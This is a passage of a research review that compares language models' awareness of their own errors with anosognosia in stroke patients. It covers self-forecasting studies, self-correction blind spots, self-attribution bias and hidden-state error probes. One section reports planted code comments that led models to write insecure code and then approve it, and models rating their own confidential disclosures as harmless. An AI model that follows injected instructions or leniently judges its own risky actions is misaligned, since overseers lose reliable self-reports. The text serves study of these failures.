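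In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would normally say. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often models changed their answers after a neutral message that the first response had been lost. Many models changed more often when told they were wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. Random guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding noise could not explain the increase for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 on either of the two question sets examined. *The Self-Execution Benchmark (2025)* found less success at a related task, in which models had to write questions they would be unable to answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

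Ackerman's results and Moran and Whiting's are compatible. Ackerman showed that models' choices depend partly on something related to their uncertainty, beyond the obvious signs of difficulty. But the controls mostly measured difficulty for people, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for nearly every language model. A model could delegate such questions without knowing anything specific to itself. Ruling this out would require testing whether a model's choices match its own failures better than they match the failures of other models with similar accuracy. Ackerman also found that newer models generally did better, so results from models released by August 2025 may understate what current ones can do.

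### Forecasts after failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model forecast its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task, earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and learned the result. Half of the tasks were within the models' abilities, so a model that accepted every contract or chose at random would break even on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The instructions included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

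Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's forecasts and choices hardly changed, and its average profit stayed near zero. Every model still forecast a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract. Most models' forecasts became only slightly better at separating the tasks they could do from those they could not. The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious. This raised profits because their forecasts already ranked the tasks better than chance, so declining the lowest-rated ones removed more failures than successes.

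The message about each failure largely served as the comparator described in the Cognitive Awareness Model, so the experiment tested updating. GPT-4.1 updated very little even when told that it had failed. The experiment did not test whether models learn about their individual limits, because Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A good sense of what is hard for models in general would have been enough to tell the two groups apart.

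Another of their experiments demanded more of the comparator. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs, using up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Nobody told them whether they were on track, so they had to infer it from their own work and the tools' output. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Similarly, the ChatGPT and Gemini models that Cash and colleagues tested did not estimate their scores significantly better after a task than before it.

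Second attempts provide behavioural evidence of whether a model has identified why it failed, because it should then at least avoid the same fault. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent or find trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and told them not to copy any from published versions of a well-known psychological test. Three language models judged the results. For each failed question, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. It also made a plain second attempt without the advice.

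Among the second attempts that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as the first attempt, but a few kinds of fault were so common that chance alone would produce a repeat 75% of the time. Still, a model that had learned from its first fault should repeat it less often than chance.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the models kept their valid questions and retried only the others, so the share could not fall. The success rates of first and second attempts, calculated from the published totals, are more informative. When models invented questions, 17% of first attempts and about 13% of second attempts succeeded. When they looked for existing questions, the rates were 29% and about 44%. The second attempts came disproportionately from sessions that had gone badly, which would lower their success rate somewhat. Even so, the models showed little sign of learning when they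 invented questions and some sign of it when they searched for them.

Two of the three kinds of written advice helped about as much as a plain retry, and the third, an explanation of the fault, helped only modestly more. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads, falsely describing it as widely shared but not part of the psychological test. On its second attempt, it justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. These failures show that a fluent explanation of a fault is weak evidence that the next attempt will avoid it. They are not strictly reasoning failures, however, since there was no answer key, and the judges agreed only moderately with human graders.

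### A test of forecasting and revision

A better test would measure separately whether a model detects a failure, revises its forecast, and remembers the revision later. The researcher would need several sets of similarly difficult problems with answer keys, and would have to measure the model's success rate on them beforehand.

1. The model forecasts its chance of success on each problem in the first set, as a percentage and with no room to work out the answer. The researcher discards any forecast that contains an attempt.
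2. The model attempts the problems.
3. In half of the runs, it learns which answers were wrong. In the other half, it gets no feedback.
4. It forecasts its success on fresh problems of the same kind and on problems of an unrelated kind.
5. It makes the same forecasts in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier text.

The researcher can also copy each conversation after step 2 and ask the copy how many answers were wrong. This avoids prompting the original to review its work, and it has no equivalent in studies of patients, who can't be copied. If the copy reports most of the errors but the original forecasts as much success as before, the model can detect the mismatch but has not revised its self-estimate. If the copy reports hardly any errors, the model has failed to detect the mismatch.

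Suppose a model's average forecast is 90% but it solves only 40% of the problems. The table shows how to interpret its later forecasts for the same kind of problem.

| Same conversation, no feedback | Same conversation, with feedback | New conversation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 90% | It detects failures unaided and revises its forecasts |
| 90% | 45% | 90% | It revises its forecasts only when told of its failures |
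| 90% | 90% | 90% | It does not revise its forecasts even when told |
| 45% | 45% | 45% | It has kept information between conversations, or the model has changed |

In the first two cases, the researcher should also check the model's forecasts for unrelated problems. If those forecasts have fallen just as far, the model has become more pessimistic in general rather than learned about a particular weakness. Within the fresh set, forecasts should be higher for the problems the model solves than for those it fails. They should also predict the model's own results better than those of other models with similar accuracy. Otherwise the model may have learned only that this kind of problem is hard.

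If the weights and the context are the same as at the start, a model will make the same forecasts in a new conversation, apart from random variation. Its return to 90% is therefore not evidence of a faulty comparator, and it has a different cause from the similar relapse of the Alzheimer's patients after an hour. If evaluators see the result in the last row of the table, they should check for saved notes or a change of version before concluding that the model has learned a lasting lesson.

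For a model with fixed weights, it is more useful to add a short record of the earlier results to the new conversation. If the forecast falls to about 45%, the model can use such a record, but only when a person or a program supplies it. If the forecast stays at 90%, better record-keeping will not help, because the model does not revise its forecast even when given the evidence.

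## Judging one's own errors and another's

A model that gives high confidence to its own wrong answer might reject the same answer if a user sent it. The model would then be able to recognize the error, but would fail to do so in its own work. Some patients who deny being paralysed similarly recognize the paralysis when they see or describe themselves from the outside.

### Patients who see themselves from outside

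*Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a 76-year-old woman, LM, whose case Fotopoulou and colleagues had published in 2009. A stroke had paralysed her left side, but she claimed she could walk and clap her hands, and she described walks around the ward that had never happened. The researchers played her a 90-second video of herself answering questions about her movement. She immediately remarked that she had not been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later.

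The video might have worked because it showed LM as another person would see her, or because she watched it when she was not trying to move. During an attempt, a patient's intention to move may be strong enough to create the impression of having moved. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the timing.

There is little evidence for the treatment. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) lists only four patients who watched videos of themselves, none in a controlled trial. One of the four later became unaware of the paralysis again. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) describes two of the others. It reports dramatic immediate effects, but these did not automatically extend to every kind of activity. Both patients also received emotional support, which may have contributed.

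A larger study, *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022), compared 17 stroke patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 17 who were aware of theirs. Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, describes an experiment with the same design and group sizes and gives the wording of the questions. Patients rated how well they could perform seven actions, such as tying a knot or climbing a ladder, once from their own point of view and once from their physiotherapist's. The questions about the physiotherapist's view began "If the physiotherapist were here now, would he/she think...". In the 2022 study, the unaware patients acknowledged more of their paralysis when answering from someone else's point of view, while the aware patients' answers did not differ significantly.

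The patients evidently had the information that they were paralysed, but they may not have accepted it as true of themselves. Someone who has heard a physiotherapist call their arm paralysed can report that opinion correctly and still disagree with it.

The patients also judged another paralysed person's abilities, and the unaware group was somewhat less accurate than the aware group, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier study by Moro and colleagues, which Besharati cites, 11 unaware patients answered questions about themselves and about a paralysed person sitting in front of them. Four were unaware only of their own paralysis, and seven were also unaware of the other person's.

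### One solution, three variables

A researcher can run a matching test on a language model by presenting the same faulty solution to the pen problem and varying only who appears to have written it. If the model corrects 17 × 4 = 58 in one case but not the other, poor arithmetic cannot explain the difference.

Three variables are easy to confuse in such a test:

- **Actual author:** the model itself, another model or a person.
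- **Stated author:** whoever the prompt names, for instance in the sentence "another model wrote this".
- **Position:** where the solution appears in the conversation. A chat is one continuous text that markers divide into the user's turns and the model's turns, and a researcher with enough access can put any text in either.

A model keeps no separate record of which words it generated. If a researcher puts someone else's solution in the model's turn, the turn markers present it as the model's own, and only its content or style could suggest otherwise. A researcher can also copy the model's own solution into a user's message and attribute it to someone else. The actual author, the position in the conversation and the stated author can each be varied in two ways, which gives eight combinations. If a researcher simply asks a model to review its own solution and then one by another model, the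 actual author and the solution both change, and often the position does too.

### The Self-Correction Blind Spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models, none trained to reason at length, three sets of problems with faulty solutions. The first set had trivial errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second had errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems. The third had harder problems, with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui varied only where each error appeared, placing it either in the user's message, to which the model replied, or in the model's own turn, which the model then continued.

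Tsui's measure compares the model's accuracy in the two positions, where accuracy is the share of problems on which it reaches the right final answer despite the error:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but 20% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%. The measure is defined as zero for a model that never recovers from errors in the user's message, because there is no evidence that it could have corrected them.

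The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the average relative drop in accuracy when an error was moved from the user's message to the model's turn, not the share of their own errors that the models missed. Tsui also tested adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's turn. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
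|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, so the models could correct most of these errors but usually did not start to without it. However, every solution in the three sets contains an error, so the results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon correct work, as Theron's inserted doubt sometimes did.

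Where an error appears also affects what the model is expected to do next. A user who sends a question with a proposed answer seems to be asking the model to check it. But if "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own turn, the reply looks finished, so the model may end it there even if it hasn't judged the answer to be right.

Tsui found that the hidden states of two small models reflect this difference. He recorded the hidden states at the end of each error, both when it was in a user's message and when it was in the model's own turn, and averaged the difference between them. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states toward those for a user's message raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, even though the error was still in the model's turn. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The way a model represents an error's position therefore causes part of the blind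 spot. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it improved correction but hardly moved the hidden states in that direction.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets that developers use to train models. In most of the ordinary datasets, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no such words. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%, although fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics.

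Part of that improvement comes from the trained model's lower accuracy with errors in the user's message, which shrinks the measured blind spot. On the school problems, that accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while accuracy with errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The blind spot was 35%, and would have been 44% without the fall. The gain is still large, and reasoning models also had small or even negative blind spots. On the harder problems, one 70-billion-parameter model recovered from 65.6% of the errors in its own turn and 62.5% of those in the user's message.

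Models had much more difficulty correcting errors they had made themselves. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. He treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Even that bound may be too high, because a right answer on a second attempt need not mean that the model noticed the error. Moving the errors to a user's message did not lead the models to correct most of them, which suggests that the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary errors a model could catch by treating its work as someone else's.

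### More lenient ratings for one's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate work instead of waiting for them to correct it. The paper reports results for ten models but lists eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. A model rated work in the same turn in which it produced it, in a later turn of that conversation, or in a new conversation where the work appeared in a user's message. The researchers define self-attribution bias as a model rating the same work more favourably in either of the first two formats than in the new conversation.

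In one experiment, GPT-5 rated its own software repairs, and automated tests determined whether each repair worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 in the same turn as the repair. This means that about 1% of pairs of one working and one failing repair were ranked wrongly in a new conversation, and about 11% in the same turn. Ratings were higher in the original conversation than in a new one, and the increase was larger for failing repairs than for working ones.

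When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the format implied that Claude had written them. The loss of discrimination therefore depended on both who actually wrote the repairs and their position. Developers often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere, and such a test would have missed this problem.

The stated author mattered much less. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure code in a new conversation and either told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Telling a model to treat its work as someone else's is therefore unlikely to have the same effect as moving the work to a new conversation.

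The bias also affected decisions about risk. In one experiment, the researchers planted comments in software files telling the model to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where it did. Models were five times as likely to approve such code in one setting when the format implied that it was their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after disclosing the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. These are failures to judge harm rather than reasoning failures, but they suggest that the bias extends beyond checking whether code works.

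Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce its bias. The bias also appeared in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios that the rating models had not produced, where ratings shifted when the format implied that the rating model had taken the action. The effect of actual authorship on the bias is clearest for code.

The three formats roughly parallel LM's video, which changed her viewpoint and the timing at once. Waiting until a later turn raised GPT-5's AUROC by only 0.03, while moving the repair to a new conversation raised it by a further 0.07. Viewpoint seems to have mattered more than timing for this model, but this is only one experiment, and a later turn is a very short delay.

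### Detecting edits to a chain of thought

If models are lenient toward their own work because they recognize it, they should be able to tell it from other work at least some of the time. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues tested the related ability to notice changes to one's own reasoning in four large open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They gave each model its own chains of thought on science, general academic and competition mathematics questions. They had altered half of these, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

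Without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did no better than chance. With a warning, most results were only modestly above chance, and many were not significantly so. On the science and general academic questions, most results were not significantly better than guessing even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar when they replaced the whole chain of thought with another model's.

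Napa and colleagues repeated the test with altered and unaltered chains of thought that other models had written. No model was significantly better at detecting alterations to its own reasoning than to other models'. On the general academic questions, GPT-OSS and Kimi did slightly better with other models' reasoning. The researchers see this as strong evidence against a form of self-awareness. But with 200 questions in each condition, a difference would have to be around 10 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a small advantage for a model's own reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

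In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had been inserted, deleted or paraphrased and asked them to locate the change. The models located only a few percent of deletions and paraphrases. They found an irrelevant inserted step much more often, from 42.5% of the time for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen. In a separate test, where the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the previous ones, detection fell well below chance. The models seem to notice text that is out of place more readily than text they would not have written.

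### Reconciling the results

The three studies appear to disagree. Tsui found that models responded very differently to errors in their own turn than to the same errors in a user's message. Khullar and colleagues found such a difference for code, but mainly when the model had written the code itself. Napa and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own reasoning.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the models to do. Claude Sonnet 4, which was tested in two of the studies, had a blind spot of 41.4% for errors inserted into its turn in Tsui's test, where nobody asked it to check. When Khullar and colleagues asked it to rate another model's code in a format that implied the code was its own, it separated working from failing code almost perfectly. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but asking for a rating may prompt the model to start checking,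 much as "Wait" does.

The edit-detection results measure whether a model notices changes to a chain of reasoning, which is different from recognizing errors. A good paraphrase of a correct step is still correct, so a model that finds nothing wrong with it has not made a reasoning error. Deleting steps can leave a gap without making any remaining step false. A model could therefore be poor at detecting both kinds of edit and still be excellent at catching errors. Of the edits tested, an inserted irrelevant step is the closest to an error, and models located it most easily.

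Three explanations for the differences between a model's own work and others' are worth considering.

A lack of self-correction in training data explains Tsui's results well, including the effect of his extra training and the small blind spots of reasoning models. It does less to explain why GPT-5, itself a reasoning model, rates its own code leniently when asked directly to evaluate it.

**Familiarity** is the idea that models favour text to which they assign high probability, which includes most of what they write. It cannot explain Tsui's blind spot, because the models had not written the errors. It also cannot explain GPT-5's lenient ratings by itself, because the code was equally familiar in every format and GPT-5 rated it accurately in a new conversation. Familiarity could still matter together with position, if a model is lenient only toward text that is in its own turn and resembles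 its writing. The poor detection of replaced chains of thought is some evidence against this, but text can affect a model's ratings even if the model cannot report recognizing it. Earlier studies cited by Napa and colleagues also suggest that models may recognize their final answers better than their chains of thought.

**Commitment** means that once a model has given an answer, its later output tends to agree with it. Khullar and colleagues found some support for this with multiple-choice questions. Models rated every option, chose one and rated them all again, and they gave their chosen options higher ratings the second time. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the increase, because the models had not written the options and the wording stayed the same. But Claude Sonnet 4 was not lenient toward GPT-5's code when that code appeared in its own turn, so commitment seems to depend on whether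 the answer is one the model would have given.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Rewording a model's work would help separate its commitment to a solution from its familiarity with the wording. A researcher could collect working and failing programs from a model, then have another model rename the variables and restructure the code without changing what it does. Automated tests could confirm that the failing programs still fail in the same way. The first model would still be committed to the same solution, but the code would be less familiar to it.

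The researcher would test the original programs, the reworded ones and programs by a different model of similar ability, placing each in the model's turn in some runs and in a user's message in others. The model would be asked to rate the program in half of the runs and would continue without being asked to check it in the other half. The stated author would stay the same throughout.

| Explanation | Expected result |
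|---|---|
| Commitment | The model overrates its own failing programs in its own turn, whether or not they have been reworded |
| Familiarity combined with position | The model overrates its own failing programs in its own turn, but rewording removes most of the effect |
| Training data without self-correction | The model's ratings are accurate in both positions, but it seldom corrects a failing program in its own turn unless asked, whoever wrote it |

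More than one of these results could occur, since a model might seldom start checking its work and also be lenient when it does. The test needs the working programs to show whether the model has only become more lenient in its own turn or has also, like GPT-5, become worse at telling working programs from failing ones. A stricter threshold for approval would correct the leniency, but no threshold can fully correct the second problem.

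## Errors a model registers but does not report

A model may call a wrong answer right because nothing in its computation distinguishes that answer from a right one, or its hidden states may contain information about the error that it does not report. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using the model's ratings and corrections, which record only what it writes, but they can also examine its hidden states. Clinicians have similarly described several reasons why a patient might not mention a deficit.

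### Four reasons for a missing report

The simplest reason a patient doesn't report a deficit is that they have no information about it, as in impaired self-awareness after a head injury. Prigatano and Sherer attribute this condition to damage in the brain regions that the impaired functions depend on. These patients don't argue with a clinician who describes their impairments.

A patient may also have information that they do not report. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues on patients who were unaware of their paralysis. The patients responded to targets while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral, so their brains had evidently registered something about the paralysis. Langer and Bogousslavsky also cite evidence that what patients say can conflict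 with what they intentionally do. The slower responses do not show why the patients failed to report the paralysis, since a patient in denial might react to the same words.

Prigatano and Sherer define denial as an emotional reaction, often automatic, that keeps anxiety-provoking thoughts and feelings out of awareness. A patient in denial might admit to a memory problem but insist that it doesn't affect his work, or complain that the memory test is unfair. In a Dutch study of 78 patients, clinicians' ratings of impaired self-awareness rose with injury severity (correlations of 0.3 to 0.4), while their ratings of denial were almost unrelated to it. Patients with more denial also reported slightly less anxiety, as one would expect if denial protects against it. The same patient can have both impaired self-awareness and denial.

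Finally, a patient may know about a deficit and not mind. Babinski named this indifference anosodiaphoria in 1914, and *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* places it at the mild end of anosognosia. A patient must acknowledge the deficit before indifference can be identified as anosodiaphoria, because patients with impaired self-awareness often seem indifferent too.

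How a therapist should treat a patient who doesn't report an impairment depends on the reason. Prigatano and Sherer recommend giving patients with impaired self-awareness tasks that gently reveal their limitations, but avoiding such tasks with patients in denial until someone has addressed their distress. The right fix for a model also depends on the reason. Training a model to report its internal signals of error won't help if it has none, nor will better error detection if the model ignores errors it has already described.

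| Reason for the missing report | Observation that would identify it in a model |
|---|---|
| No information | Neither the hidden states nor the model's behaviour separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem |
| Information that does not reach the report | The hidden states separate them, but the model's reports do not, whatever the consequences of admitting an error |
| Denial | The model admits more errors when admitting them has no cost, without calling more of its correct answers wrong |
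| Indifference | The model describes the specific error in its own words, but its final answer or report treats the work as sound |

A complete lack of information is hard to prove, because a better method might find some. Denial is also hard to test, because in patients it is a defence against anxiety, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model has anxiety. The nearest counterpart is an incentive from training. If developers reward answers that look correct, a model may learn to present its errors confidently. To test for this, a researcher could take a finished solution and vary only the stated consequence of admitting an error. The hidden states should indicate the error equally well in both versions, since otherwise the prompt may have made the model check harder.

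### Training a probe to detect errors

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a model's hidden states. Yuan and colleagues trained one for each of nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved 100 mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each solution. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden states by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an error score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers tried several layers of each model and kept the one that gave the best results.

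On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, reached only 0.67, because it averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Agreement among five separate solutions reached 0.82. In one wrong solution, the model correctly calculated that 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day, but multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave an error score of 0.93.

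Yuan and colleagues then applied the probe to the hidden states after only the first step of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. They call this difference concealment, which suggests something like denial. But the experiment did not vary the consequences of admitting an error, so it can't distinguish denial from information that fails to reach the report.

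The first-step result is also fairly uncertain, since it comes from 89 solutions and has a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. On the same 89 solutions, a probe at the end of the solution reached only 0.80, far below the 0.95 in the main test. The text classifier was also weak, because it relied on which words and numbers appeared and could not follow an argument. A better classifier might find more in the text. If the first step of a failed solution is correct, a high error score there predicts failure rather than detecting an error.

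### What the probe may be detecting

The results vary widely between models. The first AUROC column in the table comes from the 100 training problems, each scored by a probe that had not been trained on it. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations between the average error scores of right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, training set | AUROC, new problems | Same-problem difference (d) |
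|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.30 |

The training-set figures are probably too high because the researchers used the same figures to choose the best layer. For the smallest model, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on new problems. The two largest models have no results on new problems.

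The 72-billion-parameter model also solved oddly few problems, only about half as many as the 7-billion one. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens, so the larger model may have often run out of space. If so, its unfinished solutions would count as wrong, and a probe at the last token could easily tell a solution that stops in the middle from one that ends with an answer. The probe's AUROC of 0.98 would then be weak evidence that the model's hidden states register reasoning errors.

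Difficulty is a more general problem because a probe, like a confidence rating, can get a high AUROC just by telling hard problems from easy ones. The same-problem comparison removes this effect. If the error scores are roughly normally distributed, Qwen2.5-3B's d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, so most of the probe's apparent success on that model seems to come from differences between problems. The equivalent AUROC for the 14-billion-parameter model is about 0.54, close to chance. For the DeepSeek model, the difference was reversed but not statistically significant. These comparisons use only 13 to 24 problems per model, so they can't rule out a stronger signal.

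The probes also transferred poorly. When Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on mathematics to multiple-choice science questions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55. Even a probe trained on the science questions reached only 0.54 on new ones for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) controlled for difficulty by giving models the same multi-step arithmetic problem with and without an error in an earlier step. It tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Probes separated the two versions with AUROCs above 0.98, and probes trained on four types of error also detected a fifth type. This is better evidence that hidden states register a particular error. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and models generally handle inserted errors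 better than their own.

The probes were close to chance at predicting whether an inserted error would lead to a wrong final answer. A monitor based on such a probe could therefore detect an error in the context but not predict whether the model would recover. The models' stated confidence was no better a predictor, since it took only two values and answers with either value were wrong about equally often.

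A larger network that reads hidden states can detect errors better than a simple probe. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters. Its inputs are the hidden states from the whole solution and the model's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. On competition mathematics, its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. For the smallest Qwen3 model, Gnosis reached 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a probe that used only the final answer token.

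Models that read only the finished text came close to Gnosis, and sometimes did better. A judge with 8 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the smallest Qwen3 model's mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gnosis on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics, 0.92 to 0.85, and on the smallest Qwen3 model's trivia answers, 0.90 to 0.87. A competent reader can find a wrong step in the text, so a high AUROC from hidden states doesn't show that they contain information the text lacks. Gnosis's clearest advantages are its speed and its ability to judge a solution before it is finished. It came close to its final accuracy after seeing 40% of a solution, although some of this early success may again reflect the problem's difficulty.

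Gnosis also worked on models it was not trained on. A version trained on the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.93 on math answers from a larger reasoning model in the same family, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that larger model. It therefore detects signs of failure that related models share. Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a self-awareness mechanism, but in the clinical comparison it is closer to a brain scanner than to a patient's insight, because the language model receives its verdict only if someone adds it to the context.

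### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using this information to improve two Qwen models' answers.

First, they changed the hidden states during a solution by subtracting the pattern that the probe associates with errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest version lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

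Each model next wrote several solutions to a problem, and the one with the lowest error score was chosen. With 12 solutions per problem, the smaller model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was right. A probe that could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 should have come close to 88%. This is strong further evidence that the probe mainly ranks problems by difficulty.

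Asking the models to review every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. When the researchers requested a review only of solutions they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. Better detection would therefore have made almost no difference here, because the models could rarely repair their errors when asked. Theron's inserted doubt worked better, perhaps because it came right after the first wrong step.

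Finally, Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a correct solution and blended them into a new attempt at the same problem. In the smaller model, an equal blend of old and new states reduced accuracy from 65% to zero and made the output incoherent. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but an intervention that stops the model from writing coherently is a poor test of what one signal does. In a gentler version, which subtracted only the error pattern, the larger model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. Those two percentages are consistent with a test on only 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems.

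The failures show that these particular methods don't work well, but error signals could still affect what a model does. Phan and colleagues, for example, improved recovery from inserted mistakes by strengthening a different pattern in the hidden states. Goel and colleagues had mixed results. When their probe detected an error in Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score, which corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Two other methods made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

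The best evidence that a model uses such a signal comes from factual questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 trivia questions, then asked it to judge whether each of its answers was correct. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers recorded the model's hidden states at the line break just after each answer. The model computes these before it processes the request for a judgment, so the request can't have influenced them.

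Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.96). The best combination of behavioural measures, including stated confidence, reached 0.72. The researchers also corrupted the model's information about its answer, which made it worse at detecting errors. When they then restored the original hidden states at the line break, error detection recovered. This shows that the model can use the signal to reach its verdict, which Yuan and colleagues' probes could not show.

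The result also suggests why many errors went unreported. The signal closely matched the verdict, so when Gemma accepted a wrong answer, the signal usually resembled that of an acceptable one. In those cases, the model may have lacked information about the error rather than failed to report it. This is only suggestive, because the probe was trained to predict the verdict, and another probe might find information about correctness that the verdict does not reflect. The questions also tested factual recall, so the same mechanism may not operate in long chains of reasoning.

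Other studies found larger gaps between internal signals and reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence performed close to chance. The paper attributes this to a readout failure, in which the information exists but does not reach the generated text.

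*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models' statements about having an answer on the tip of the tongue matched their behaviour. The number of these statements ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while a count based on behaviour ranged only from 132 to 521. The statements apparently depended more on the model family than on the model's current state. Several computed signals did separate failed attempts from successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84. However, the variety among 20 sampled answers was a better signal than the hidden-state probe, and measuring it only requires running the model 20 times.

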